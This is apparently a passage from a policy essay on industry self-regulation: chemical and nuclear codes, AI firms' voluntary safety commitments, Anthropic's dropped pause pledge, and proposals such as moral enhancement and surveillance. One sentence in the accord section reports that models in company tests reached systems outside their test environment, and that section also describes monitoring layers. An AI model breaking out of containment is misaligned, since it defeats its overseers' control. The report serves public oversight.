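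The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, and the cuts sped up after 1990, but mostly among companies outside the association. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study measured only emissions, but the code also covered preparation for accidents.

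The results may have been poor partly because the chemical companies wanted to save their reputation, which they could do by changing public opinion as well as by polluting less. The Ethiopian herders described earlier, by contrast, depended on the forest they were protecting. When outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company gets the benefit of the code without the expense of following it.

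King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful codes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have outsiders check compliance. According to a federal report cited there, his research with Lenox helped to improve Responsible Care.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies created a much stricter system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know which precautions a careless operator is likely to skip. The institute grades each plant and shares the results with the heads of the other companies, so executives whose plants get poor grades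 are embarrassed in front of peers whose respect they want.

The companies also share the financial consequences of an accident. Under American law, if damages exceed the responsible company's own insurance, every reactor operator must contribute up to a fixed limit. The companies also insure their plants jointly, and the institute's grades affect what each pays. A badly run reactor is therefore a financial risk to all of them, and another meltdown could also turn the public against nuclear power.

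The institute can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail and judged it highly successful, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the institute had given the commission its own assessment of a plant only twice, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. A few such cases can be enough to make all the institute's other warnings credible.

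Comparing two industries cannot show which of these features mattered most. The institute also benefited from dealing with only a few dozen companies and from regulation that limited competition between them. A utility with captive customers loses little by letting another utility's engineers inspect its control room, but an AI company that opened its laboratory to a competitor's engineers could lose its lead.

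## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and report their dangers to the public. Nobody at the time set up an equivalent of the nuclear operators' institute, which sends inspectors into its members' plants and can turn to a regulator. Eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

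### Scoring the promises of 2023

No official inspector checked whether the companies kept their commitments, so outside researchers had to. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 judgements. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

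The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The table gives some of the individual indicators.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Reports what its model should not be used for | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
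| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Tests for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also advertises the model, but far fewer showed that they had taken steps that don't attract customers.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but 17 fits the company scores it reports. Some of the zeros mean little, because the White House asked every company for the same commitments, including some that mostly do not develop models.

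Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and mostly got credit automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

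### Why a missing disclosure is not proof of a breach

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing evidence that it had. A company may also have good reasons to say little about security, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief.

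If a company publishes no proof that it protects its model weights well, that is still some evidence that it doesn't. Suppose that half of all companies protect their weights well, and that 40 percent of those publish proof while the other companies have none to publish. A company that has published nothing then has a 37.5 percent chance of protecting its weights well (0.3 ÷ 0.8), compared with 50 percent for all companies. The evidence is weaker when fewer of the careful companies publish proof.

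A good score doesn't prove compliance either, because it rests on the company's own account. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first promises, describes how companies could keep to the wording of a commitment while doing little. For example, they had promised rewards for outsiders who reported flaws, but the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. A whistleblower also told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A company that did this could still truthfully report having tested the model.

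The companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed two months later. This gap more likely reflects which companies signed first than any effect of signing early on how seriously they took the promise. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. The start-up Inflection signed in the first group but scored only 37 percent. The other six early signers were large or leading developers, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

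Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the scores don't measure how much the promises changed their behavior. Most of the leading developers would probably have tested their models anyway. High compliance may partly reflect promises that were easy to keep, as with treaties that require states to do only what they already planned.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

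The record on publication is mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, but missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August. The Seoul signers had also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model.

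Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but the promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check because each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It is also the promise that could cost a company the most to keep.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made such a promise before the Seoul summit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*), regardless of what other companies did.

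In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that requirement. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post announcing the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
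- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade others to act too.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

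Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In place of the old promise, the policy makes commitments that depend on what competitors do.

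| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for the same effort or less | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
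| A close rival is careless | No promise to delay |

In public goods game terms, Anthropic's promise changed from unconditional to conditional cooperation. The last row describes a close race with a careless rival. This is the most dangerous situation in the race models described earlier, and the one where a promise to pause would matter most.

The second commitment is also fragile, because it applies only if *all* close rivals have strong measures. If there are four close rivals and each independently has an 80 percent chance of having them, the chance that the condition holds is only 41 percent (0.8^4). Anthropic must also have strong evidence about each rival, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

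Whether a lone pause would do harm depends on facts that nobody knows. Suppose a company's models add 10 points of catastrophic risk, its rivals' models add 40, and its safety research removes a fifth of the rivals' share as long as the company stays at the frontier. Pausing would remove 10 points and add back 8, a net reduction of 2. If the research would remove a third of the rivals' share instead, pausing would increase the total risk. These numbers are invented. Any company, including each of the rivals, can argue that pausing alone would do harm, but it has to estimate the real numbers to do so, and it earns far more money if its estimates favor continuing.

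The policy's history also shows how easily a company can change a promise that only it controls. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its version history and argues that the risks at that level did not require such protection. That may be right, but any change needs only the approval of the company's board, after the board consults a trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

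The result is discouraging but not decisive evidence on whether a company will keep a promise its rivals have not made. Anthropic withdrew the promise in advance, and gave its reasons publicly, because it foresaw that keeping it might require large sacrifices. It did not break the promise under pressure from a rival's release. Still, competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that its maker can withdraw whenever it expects to regret it.

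### The critics

Some critics credited Anthropic with candour. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but thought this was better done openly than by silently breaking them later.

Others were harsher. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signers include Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signers want AI built as fast as possible, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

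The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. It also said that the company warns about AI systems that build better AI systems while presenting them to investors as an advantage, and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public.

The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because the company announced the February change and explained it at length. The charge about reputation is more serious. If people joined or invested in Anthropic partly because it had promised to pause, the company kept those benefits after withdrawing the promise. The chemical companies' code raised a similar problem, since membership could improve a firm's image without improving its conduct. Two months earlier, a departing researcher had accused Anthropic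 of gambling with people's lives, and the company had replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both sides could be right, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be unsafe.

### A delay that nobody required

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back anyway. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The two measures differ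 because a company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally.

The delay shows that a company can pause without having promised to. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy saying that it remained free to pause. Public criticism may have encouraged the decision, though the company had presumably planned a November start to training before the statement appeared. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to cost it much. A year-long pause with a rival close behind would be a much harder test.

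Anthropic has also sought restraint across the industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that in June 2026 the company called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) describes how the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. If they meant it, they faced an assurance dilemma rather than an ordinary social dilemma. But agreeing that everyone should slow down does not commit any company to a date or a limit, and a company that kept its old pace could say it was waiting for the others.

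### The White House accord of 2026

Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the next set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed commitments in 2023, are not among the six companies.

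*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all already disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

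The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
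| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal rules for those safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping the accord |

This improves on 2023, because outsiders can easily see whether a company has announced a plan or hired an auditor by the deadline. But a company could meet every deadline without making a model safer. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the last item requires companies only to "aim" for a meeting. Each company also hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, so the public may never learn what the auditor found.

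The accord sets no consequences for signers that fail to keep it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

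The government could still put pressure on a company that embarrassed it by ignoring the accord. It had ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June, within days of the model's release, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. However, companies cannot easily predict a penalty that no rule describes, and officials may use it against firms they dislike rather than careless ones.

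Another of the administration's voluntary arrangements is hard to judge because its terms are secret. An executive order of 2 June relies on a confidential framework for government review of the most advanced models. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Companies may well be following it closely, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the text.

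### What the European Union can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or take it off the European market.

It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the limit is €15 million, or 15 percent of turnover.

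| | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Six signers | All that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
| Who examines the models | The company and an auditor it hires | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| Penalty for failure | None stated | Fines, restrictions or removal from the market |
| How to avoid the rules | Do not sign, or ignore them | Leave the European market |

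For the richest companies, losing European customers is probably a bigger threat than the fine. A company that expected a few months' lead to be worth tens of billions might treat a €1.2 billion fine as the price of moving faster, as the parents in Haifa seem to have treated the day-care centres' small fine as the price of arriving late.

The Act applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, so it may not cover a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory. A theft or an accident could happen there before any release. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show how firmly it will use them or whether they make companies behave better. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work better, and that is still true.

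### What voluntary commitments are good for

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they can be adopted faster than laws. The first seven companies signed less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. A law cannot prevent harm that happens before it takes effect. Voluntary commitments may also be the only restraint available where a government does not want to legislate.

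Voluntary rules are also easier to correct. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy in less than three years, and some of the changes fixed mistakes. The first version required new tests every three months, which led staff to test often rather than well. The company changed the interval to six months, which would have taken a legislature much longer. But the same flexibility also let the company remove the promise to pause.

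Companies can also try out rules that governments later adopt. Within months of Anthropic publishing its framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. Anthropic says the ideas behind these frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European codes of practice, under which developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the laws and codes clearly resemble the frameworks. It also says its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Those filters, which it began using in May 2025, made its models safer whether or not any rival copied them.

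Few defenders of voluntary commitments consider them enough. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Anthropic's policy now says that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

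## Would enforcement, screening or changing people work better?

Instead of relying on promises, societies could use outside enforcement, such as the third-party oversight that Anthropic now recommends. They could also choose more carefully who gets access to dangerous technology, or try to make people less willing to misuse it. But the people who run such systems also differ in how cooperative they are, so the variation that makes norms unreliable affects these alternatives too.

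### The case for making people more moral

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that human morality has fallen dangerously far behind technology. People evolved in small societies where everyone knew each other and nobody could affect more than their immediate surroundings. Nuclear weapons gave a few states the power to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to gain similar power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism.

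Persson and Savulescu also argue that it is much easier to do harm than good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but they rarely get a chance to save as many. A person's life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to kill, while a rescuer protects only one of them for the moment. In the worst case, which they call "Ultimate Harm", a single act could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, but no single act could guarantee that it continues forever.

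They conclude that people urgently need moral enhancement, meaning stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice. Education helps, but they think it has achieved little since Confucius and Socrates compared with technology, partly because people often know what is right but aren't motivated to do it. So they want research into drugs and genetic changes that would strengthen moral motivation. They think this could work because altruism and the sense of justice seem to be partly biological, citing similarities between identical twins and differences in empathy between women and men.

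The evidence on cooperation and violence gives their argument mixed support. The twin study described earlier found only small genetic influences on how people play the public goods game. El Salvador's homicide rate fell by about 90% in five years without any change in its people's biology. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* lists the neglect of such structural causes among the common objections to moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu can reply that better circumstances reduce ordinary violence without eliminating it, and that one outbreak could now end all life on Earth.

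### Freedom and the God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher Harris (2010) objects that people must remain "free to fall", a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He thinks there is no virtue in doing what one has to do, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also destroy goodness. He adds that he would not want to give up freedom in order to survive.

Persson and Savulescu reply that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and that someone who could never bring himself to torture a child is no less free than someone who feels tempted. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they defend a more extreme thought experiment, the "God Machine". This computer reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder, torture or rape, but leaves people free to steal or cheat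 on their taxes. Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine would take away some freedom, but think the freedom to commit atrocities is worth very little compared with the harm to the victims. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017), Pugh also finds it hard to see why the freedom to do wrong should outweigh the value of people behaving morally.

Persson and Savulescu have the better argument about mass murder. Police already stop people who are planning attacks, and hardly anyone objects that this takes away the plotters' freedom. But the God Machine prevents bad acts without making people better, as Persson and Savulescu admit. It is a perfect form of enforcement, which raises the question of who would program it. They suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents, but that the machine should stop the assembly from ever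 permitting the killing or torture of innocent people.

### Could a treatment work?

Harris's practical objections are harder to answer. He doubts that any drug could remove harmful aversions, such as racism, without also weakening useful ones, such as horror at torture. He also points out that incompetent people can cause disasters, and moral enhancement would not make them competent. Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement is necessary but not sufficient. They acknowledge that it has risks, but say that the drugs Harris supports for improving thinking do too.

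Other critics doubt that a treatment could make anyone more moral. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller compares moral enhancement to the treatment of Alex, the violent narrator of the novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Doctors condition Alex to feel sick at the thought of violence, so he stops hurting people without coming to care about them. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow (2013) notes that a sedative gas can stop an assault, but nobody would call that moral enhancement. He thinks even drugs that change people's feelings fall well short of making them better people.

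Persson and Savulescu replied to both critics in *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement* (2014). As they explain in their 2016 paper, they want people to feel more sympathy when they have reason to, which requires noticing and thinking about others' suffering. They agree that sympathy without good judgement often goes to the people nearby instead of those who need it most. For preventing a catastrophe, though, it hardly matters whether a would-be attacker becomes good or merely loses interest in attacking.

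Agar warns in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015) that attempts to improve moral motivation would almost inevitably make some of it worse. A pill is unlikely to improve moral judgements directly, so it would have to act on something narrower, such as empathy. For example, a leader with more empathy for his own citizens but no stronger sense of justice might retaliate more fiercely when someone harmed them. Persson and Savulescu, in their *Reply to commentators on Unfit for the Future* (2015), name altruism and a sense of justice as the main dispositions to enhance. Strengthening the two together might prevent some of these imbalances, but nobody has a treatment that does this. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017) predicts that enhancement will change how people make certain moral decisions but not others.

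Even a good treatment would have to reach the right people. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy civilization. If a treatment reached 90 percent of humanity and worked on 90 percent of them, about 1,500 of these people would remain. If each could kill a million people, 1,200 would be enough to devastate civilization. The real number remaining would probably be higher, because people who want to destroy civilization are unlikely to volunteer for treatment. Persson and Savulescu once wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. But a government that could treat everyone on Earth against their will would already have most of the power it needed to police them.

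Research into moral enhancement might also increase the danger. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon discuss a dilemma that they credit to the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton. The science that might produce moral treatments also adds to the knowledge that could destroy humanity, but the treatments will never exist without it. Carter and Gordon think the dilemma is less serious than it looks because improving people's minds includes making them wiser, and wisdom is partly moral. That may be true of an ideal treatment, but an attacker needs skill much more than wisdom. Persson and Savulescu admit that discovering and applying moral treatments may take too long. In the near future, then, changing people mostly means educating them, improving their circumstances and persuading extremists to abandon their views.

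### Changing a few powerful states

Bostrom thinks changing the motives of a few powerful states is far more practical than changing those of everyone who might want to destroy civilization. A more peaceful attitude between two rivals could greatly reduce the danger of a first strike, just as less enmity led to more precautions in the AI race model described earlier.

Changing people does not require drugs. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 but now share a currency and an open border. Trade, shared institutions, a common enemy and Germany's total defeat probably all contributed, though nobody would want to repeat the defeat. Such changes can also take decades, a new leader can undo them quickly, and they do nothing about lone attackers.

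### Screening the people with access

Another approach is to accept that people differ and keep dangerous people away from the technology. Bostrom points out that a destructive invention may at first require special equipment and training, so only scientists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Carefully screening job applicants could then reduce the risk for several years while governments prepare for the technology to become easier to use. He also suggests licensing amateur biologists and letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so fewer people need their own machines.

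Suppose 20,000 people apply for such jobs, and 20 of them are destructive. A test identifies 90 percent of the destructive applicants but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the others. It would turn away 18 destructive people and 999 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of those rejected would be harmless. That error rate may be acceptable when the only penalty is having to find another job, but it would be outrageous to imprison people on the basis of such a test.

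Real tests are probably much less accurate. The research described earlier found that personality traits predict behavior only weakly, and a clever applicant can guess which answers an employer wants. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who wrote the report on cruel dictators, have called for measures of malevolence that are hard to fake, but researchers would first have to develop them. People also change after they are hired. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot with a valid medical certificate hid his illness from his employer, locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

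### Sharing control

After the Germanwings crash, many airlines began to require two people in the cockpit at all times. Shared control is valuable because it works without knowing who is dangerous. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destructive, that is also the risk of giving one person sole control of a dangerous technology. If five people decide by majority vote, at least three must be destructive for the technology to be used destructively. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the probability is about 10 × 0.001³, or 1 in 100 million.

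The difference matters even more when many places have the technology. If 1,000 laboratories have one controller each, the chance that at least one controller is destructive is 63 percent. If each laboratory has five independent controllers instead, the chance that destructive people have a majority in at least one laboratory is about 1 in 100,000.

These low probabilities depend on the controllers being independent, as the following examples show.

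| Who controls the technology | Chance that destructive people decide |
|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 1,000 |
| Majority of three independent people | About 1 in 330,000 |
| Majority of five independent people | About 1 in 100 million |
| Majority of five, two of whom always obey a third | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Majority of five, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a destructive group chose them all | About 1 in 10,000 |
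| Majority of five, each ten times as likely to be destructive | About 1 in 100,000 |

Obedience can remove almost all the benefit of requiring several people to agree. If two members of a five-person panel always vote with a third, that third person controls the majority, and the panel is no safer than one person. Similarly, no officer in an American nuclear missile crew can launch a missile alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the officers train to obey a valid order.

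Shared selection is dangerous because one bad choice can affect the whole panel. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a destructive leader picks all five members for their loyalty is enough to make the panel about 10,000 times as dangerous as an independent one. Members who trained together, share an ideology or depend on the same employer may also make the same mistakes.

People who seek control of a dangerous technology may be more likely than average to use it destructively. Someone who enjoys dominating others has an extra reason to want the position, and someone without scruples can lie or threaten to get it. If this makes each controller ten times as likely to be destructive, the risk from a panel of five that decides by majority rises about a thousandfold, because three members must be destructive. Institutions can reduce this risk by having different bodies appoint the members, limiting their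 terms or drawing some of them at random from qualified people. They can also require a majority to start a dangerous activity but let any one member stop it, since a mistaken stop is usually easier to reverse.

Shared control works only for activities that happen inside an institution. It cannot restrain someone who works alone with materials that anybody can buy.

### Policing everyone

Bostrom's solution for that situation is preventive policing, which would let governments intercept anyone who started preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a system in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of the world's income.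 It might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

Bostrom thinks that some dangers would require global governance as well as preventive policing by separate states, because one state that refused to monitor its citizens could become a base for attackers, and states themselves may want to use a devastating weapon. Global governance would have to be strong enough to ban a weapon everywhere, inspect every country and stop arms races. His argument supports only the ability to prevent acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization, so it does not require a world government with power over everything.

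The best argument for starting early is that there may not be time later. A scientific paper could reveal an easy method of mass killing, and governments might then have only days or hours to respond. A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, and a treaty could take decades. The nuclear powers have known for generations that their weapons could destroy them, yet they have not agreed to give them up. Bostrom suggests states could build surveillance systems in advance and leave them mostly unused.

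But mass surveillance would affect huge numbers of innocent people. If software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, there would be 8,000 daily false alarms. Most might lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. But Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters in the world, 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned.

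### Who would control the enforcers?

Enforcers vary as much as anyone else. If the world had one surveillance officer for every 10,000 people, it would have 800,000 officers, and if 0.1 percent of them were destructive, that would be 800 people. Shared control could limit what each of them could do, and Bostrom imagines both software and people watching the officers for abuse. These safeguards give little protection against the government that appoints and commands all the officers. Surveillance protects whoever controls it, just as the cockpit doors that airlines had strengthened against hijackers let the Germanwings co-pilot keep the captain out.

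Bostrom says that his paper leaves out most of the arguments against his proposals and does not judge whether they would be worthwhile overall. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let a dominant group force its beliefs on everyone else, and that even a system kept on standby would make oppression easier. A world government would be a single point of failure, because no independent country would be left to show a better way.

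These dangers should be weighed against the danger of catastrophe. Suppose a world government with total surveillance had a 0.1 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, or about 10 percent over a century. If permanent tyranny is as bad as the devastation of civilization, the government would have to lower the chance of devastation by at least 10 percentage points per century to offset that risk. Nobody can estimate the probability of either outcome well.

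Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarianism turns some of its victims against humanity. Stronger policing could therefore produce more radicals, which would seem to justify still more policing. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards murder her father. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and a very effective system might still do more good than harm. If it stopped 90 percent of attacks, attempts would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit, but they would only have to double if it stopped half.

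Ćirković would prefer to deradicalize extremists and map possible technologies in advance, so that governments could avoid the dangerous ones instead of watching everybody. The map would be hard to make, and attackers could also use it to find dangerous technologies.

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. The ideal system would detect preparations for a catastrophe and give people strong guarantees that it could not be used for anything else. Nielsen notes that most existing surveillance has little outside oversight and rarely divides the work between bodies with different motives, so there is plenty of room for improvement. But he does not claim to know how to build such a system, and its guarantees would depend on institutions strong enough to enforce them against their own government.

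### Is the danger growing?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world needs such drastic measures. He had never seen a data series showing that technology is making small groups more destructive, whether through guns, germs, computer hacking or anything similar, though people often say it is. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon scored about the same per dollar on an index of lethality, and that heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

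Hanson also warns against designing institutions around extreme cases. People can always imagine some disasters that only more governance could prevent and others that only less governance could prevent, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He would rather improve the quality of governance first.

A flat trend is a good reason not to put cameras around everyone's necks today, but it is weaker evidence about future inventions. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb of 1945 from a graph of the power of single bombs up to 1944. Hanson can reply that the atomic bomb took an enormous government program, so it does not show that small groups are becoming more dangerous. Sandberg's comparison also dates from 2018, and someone should repeat it now that AI is much more capable.

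### Conditional promises, inspection and liability

Some arrangements fall between unaided norms and total surveillance. In these, parties restrain themselves only if others do, and outsiders check that they comply. In the earlier example of two AI companies, each earned 10 if both were careful and 4 if neither was, but distrust could still lead both to cut corners.

A conditional promise removes the need for trust. Suppose two companies will both cut corners unless they reach an agreement, and each can sign a promise not to cut corners that takes effect only if the other signs too. If both sign, each earns 10. If only one signs, the promise never takes effect and each earns 4, the same as if neither had signed. A company therefore loses nothing by signing.

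This is enough only if neither company would gain by cheating. Suppose a company that secretly cuts corners while its rival is careful earns 12. If inspectors catch it in time, they end the agreement and the company earns 4. If they catch it with probability *d*, cheating earns 12 − 8*d* on average, which is less than 10 when *d* is above one quarter. Even fairly unreliable inspection could therefore keep both companies honest. Inspection would have to be much better if one undetected breach could cause a catastrophe, because some companies miscalculate or take foolish risks.

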